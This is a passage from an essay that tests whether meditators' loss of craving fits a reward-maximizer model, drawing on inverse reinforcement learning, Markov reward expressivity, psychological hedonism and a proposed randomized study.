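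### Telling goals from errors

To infer a reward, researchers also have to assume something about how well the agent pursues it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods use a constant discount factor, although a lot of behavioural research suggests people don't discount the future this way. A wrong assumption like this could easily mislead someone studying meditators.

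Suppose eating a cake is worth 6 to a woman now, and skipping it is worth 10 to her later. If she counts later rewards at half their size, skipping it is worth only 5, so she eats the cake. Then a mindfulness course makes her more patient, and she counts later rewards at 80% of their size. Skipping the cake is now worth 8, so she turns it down. The cake is still worth 6 to her, but a researcher who assumes that her patience hasn't changed will conclude that she has relearned its value and now puts it below 5.

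Better assumptions can reduce such errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't get them from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A man who leaves his cake to go and meditate could fit any of these descriptions:

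| What he wants | How he chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Quiet | Sensibly |
| Cake | Badly, because he keeps making the same mistake |
| To avoid quiet | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what he wants |
| To do whatever he is doing | By taking the largest immediate reward |

We can fill in the details so that all five men act identically in every situation. We would then learn nothing by watching them for longer or in more places.

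Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest account doesn't help, at least in any reasonable programming language. A full account of a person's goals and mistakes is enough to work out his behaviour. A program that describes the behaviour directly and attaches an empty goal, as in the fourth row, is therefore about as short as any account can be. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects him. Reversing both his goal and his planner gives an account in which he wants the opposite, and this is about as simple as the realistic one.

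People nonetheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" that we didn't learn from observation. One might be that people usually know what they want. Gary Weber's statement that he wanted his thoughts to stop is evidence about his goal if we accept this assumption, but otherwise it is just more behaviour to explain. Brain scans could tell us more about how he chooses, but we would still have to decide which brain processes represent his goals and which produce his mistakes.

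### What rewards cannot express

We can always find a reward that fits what a person did, but not always one that fits everything he would accept or prefer. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can understand all goals and purposes as maximizing expected total reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend on the present situation and action but not on anything earlier.

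Suppose someone wants exactly one dessert a day, at either lunch or dinner. Let L be the extra reward for having dessert at lunch and D the extra reward for having it at dinner. Dessert only at lunch must earn more reward than no dessert, so L must be greater than 0. Dessert only at dinner must earn more reward than dessert at both meals, so D must be greater than L + D, which means L is less than 0. No value of L satisfies both conditions.

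This example has the same structure as one that Abel and colleagues use. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A meditator who wants to stick to one technique, but doesn't mind which, has a similar goal. Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small simulated environments, and nearly every setting they tried included some tasks that no Markov reward could express.

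The difficulty disappears if the situation includes what the agent has already done. If someone remembers at dinner what she had for lunch, her reward for eating dessert can depend on whether she skipped it earlier. People have memories, so these examples are weak evidence against a reward-maximizer model of people.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They have to meet five conditions, and some meditators' preferences might not.

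| Condition | What it requires | Who might break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Someone who cannot compare life in a monastery with raising a family |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | No obvious example |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't change the preference | Someone who wants pleasure as long as the expected harm stays under a limit |
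| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Someone who would accept no risk of killing, whatever the pleasure |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures cannot reverse which is better | Someone who would rather have parties now but quiet evenings after ten years of practice |

The last condition comes from the way rewards add up:

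u(event, then future) = r(event) + γ × u(future)

Here u is how good the whole sequence is. If the same event comes before two different futures, the totals differ only in the last term. Since γ is never negative, the event can shrink the difference between the futures but can't reverse it. A man who thinks parties are better for him than quiet evenings if he never meditates, but worse if he does, therefore breaks the rule.

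This may be the closest that losing craving comes to refuting the descriptive reading, but we can solve it the same way as the dessert problem, by treating "has practised for ten years" as part of the man's situation. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four conditions are enough if rewards can depend on everything that has happened so far.

The other exceptions have no special connection with craving. Anyone with an absolute principle breaks continuity, although people who say they would accept no risk of killing someone usually still drive cars. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function also can't represent incomparable goals. Someone torn between a monastery and a family may have such goals, but so may someone torn between two careers.

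Complete equanimity violates none of the conditions, because a constant reward would perfectly express the preferences of someone equally content with every outcome. Irrational behaviour isn't a counterexample either, because the conditions concern people's goals, which Bowling and colleagues distinguish from how people pursue them.

### The old dispute about pleasure

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for about three centuries. The pleasure reading is essentially psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the absence of pain. In the 1720s Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, objected that pleasure often depends on already wanting something else. He argued that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food.

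Sober (1992) objected that Butler's observation doesn't explain why people want things in the first place. A man's pleasure in quiet may depend on his wanting quiet, but he may want it only because he expects to enjoy it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, accepts that Butler failed to refute hedonism, but thinks his observation still blocks the inference that, because getting what people want usually feels good, the good feeling must be what they ultimately wanted. If some pleasures arise because people got what they wanted, hedonism is no longer the best explanation of this pattern. Similarly, Weber's love of sitting doesn't show that he sat for pleasure.

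Butler's observation doesn't apply to every pleasure, though. Tilley notes that we can enjoy a cool breeze without having wanted it first. Jhāna seems more like the breeze, since wanting it tends to drive it away.

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes two versions of psychological hedonism. In the first, people ultimately want only pleasure. In the second, they may want other things for their own sake, but a desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure. The second is the training reading with pleasure as the reward. It can even account for a monk who wants sex all his life but never has it, because he may enjoy imagining it.

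Garson supports the second view with an experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. A rat drank sugar water and became nauseous hours later. It still sought sugar water afterwards, but when it tasted some, it felt sick at once and quickly stopped wanting it. The bad feeling changed the rat's goal without having to be part of that goal. The rat had to taste the water again before its desire changed, much as Brewer expects smokers to notice what a cigarette is like before they want it less.

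The dispute about what people ultimately want is hard to settle by observing behaviour. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selfish motives could explain the results of psychological experiments on helping just as well as altruistic ones, so they turned to evolution instead. As Garson explains, they thought that parents who care directly about their children would be more reliable than parents who care only because they expect to enjoy it, since the second kind would lose interest if they stopped expecting enjoyment. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that this expectation might be too deeply fixed for any evidence to dislodge, in which case both kinds of parent would behave the same way.

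For meditators, the comparable question is who keeps practising after they stop expecting to enjoy it. A hedonist who replies that these people must still expect to enjoy it deep down makes the theory much harder to test. Garson acknowledges a similar danger for the second view, which would be trivial if "pleasure" just meant whatever reinforces desires. But he says it would count against the view if the same brain process caused both pleasure and reinforcement, and pleasure itself contributed nothing to the reinforcement.

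### Fixing the reward in advance

Defenders of the reward-maximizer model could say in advance what evidence would count against it. Researchers would have to decide what counts as a reward before anyone starts meditation training, and keep to that decision. For example, they could measure how much people enjoy sweets, money, music, praise and an hour of quiet, and how hard they will work for each.

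Suppose that, by these measures, an evening of television is worth 8 to a man and a quiet evening is worth 3. After a year of practice, he chooses quiet every night. If the same measures now put quiet at 9, he is still choosing the larger reward. If neither score has changed, the model's prediction was wrong, and its defenders can't raise quiet to 9 just because he chose it.

Nobody can value jhāna accurately before experiencing it, so researchers would have to decide in advance how to measure the value of a new reward like this. They could test whether jhāna strengthens an unrelated habit. A practitioner would choose repeatedly between two meaningless symbols, only one of which led to ten minutes of jhāna. If he came to prefer that symbol, jhāna would be a reward in the sense the training reading requires. If he enjoyed jhāna but kept choosing at random, the pleasure wouldn't be reinforcing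 his choices.

Choices alone don't reveal the size of rewards, but measuring how much effort people will make for them helps. If a snack has a value of 10 to a person and the effort of fetching it has a value of -6, she will fetch it. If the snack's value falls to 5 and the effort is unchanged, she won't. Researchers would need to check that meditation hadn't changed how unpleasant the effort feels.

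They would also have to distinguish goals from habits. Abel and Ho describe a standard test in which experimenters move the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place probably had water as a goal, whereas a rat acting from habit would keep going there. Similarly, if meditators lost interest in practising when a drug dulled the bliss, they were probably practising for the bliss. If they carried on, they might have had another goal, or just a habit.

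### What each explanation predicts

If a person still enjoys rewards but pursues all of them less, including bliss, she has lost reward-seeking rather than redirected it. The replacement and relearning explanations predict a different pattern.

| Test | Replacement | Relearning | Real loss of reward-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practitioners who never reach jhāna | Craving falls little unless they find another new reward | Craving falls about as much as in those who reach it | Craving can fall just as much |
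| Craving when practice stops | Returns once the new reward is gone | Stays low until new experiences change the estimates | Stays low if the change is lasting |
| Things they never attended to | Craving for these falls too | Craving for these stays the same | Craving for these falls too |
| Effort spent to reach bliss | High, and higher than for the old rewards | Depends on how good bliss turns out to be | Low, even if they enjoy it |

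Practitioners who don't experience jhāna are a weak test unless researchers also measure other rewards that might replace the old ones, such as approval or the hope of a good rebirth. Craving that returns after people stop practicing would also be ambiguous. They might have lost a replacement reward, but they might also have stopped paying attention to what they consume, or lost a skill that needs regular practice.

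The third test is better at identifying relearning, unless people learn that grasping itself feels bad. In that case, craving should weaken for everything. To distinguish this from a real loss of reward-seeking, researchers could repeatedly reward eager pursuit. Grasping should return only in people who had learned to avoid it.

Measuring effort is the best way to tell replacement from a real loss. Cammarata's neglect of jhāna suggests a real loss, but satiation could also explain it, and he is only one person. Researchers would need to measure effort to help others separately, because someone who has lost craving but kept chanda should still work hard to help people.

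### A proposed study

The following proposed study would go beyond the app trials of relearning by including control groups and cravings that the training does not target.

Researchers would recruit 240 adults who had never meditated and randomly assign 80 to each of three six-month courses. The first would teach jhāna, the second close attention to one craving, and the third singing. If a fifth of each group dropped out, 64 would remain in each, giving the study about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

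Before the courses, each person would name three things they often craved, and a computer would pick one as the target. People in the attention course would work only on that craving. Everyone would squeeze a handle to earn small amounts of each of the three things, as well as money for themselves and for a charity. They would say how much they expected to enjoy each reward, and later how much they enjoyed it. The researchers would publish their list of rewards, their measures and their predictions before training began. A friend or partner would also report on each participant every month, because Martin found that people can overlook stress that is obvious to a partner.

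After six months, everyone would repeat the tests. A random half of each group would then stop practising for three months. With about 32 people in each half, this part of the study could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

Many beginners would probably not reach jhāna, so the researchers would also recruit 30 people who could already enter it at will. It is hard to measure how much these people want something they can have whenever they like, so the researchers could ask them to go without jhāna for a week and let them shorten the ban by squeezing the handle. In another week, they would do the same for a favourite food. It would be hard to check whether anyone secretly entered jhāna during the ban, but anyone who did would still show that they wanted it.

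If practitioners enjoyed jhāna more than the food but worked less to get it back, this would be strong evidence against the pleasure reading. The model would face a broader problem if newly trained people enjoyed every reward on the published list as much as before and worked less for each, but still squeezed just as hard for the charity. Its defenders could suggest that giving had become more pleasant, but the participants' ratings would already show whether it had. Defenders who proposed a reward that wasn't on the list would have to measure it in a new study.

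A negative result would be less informative, because whatever changed in Weber may take much longer than six months to appear.
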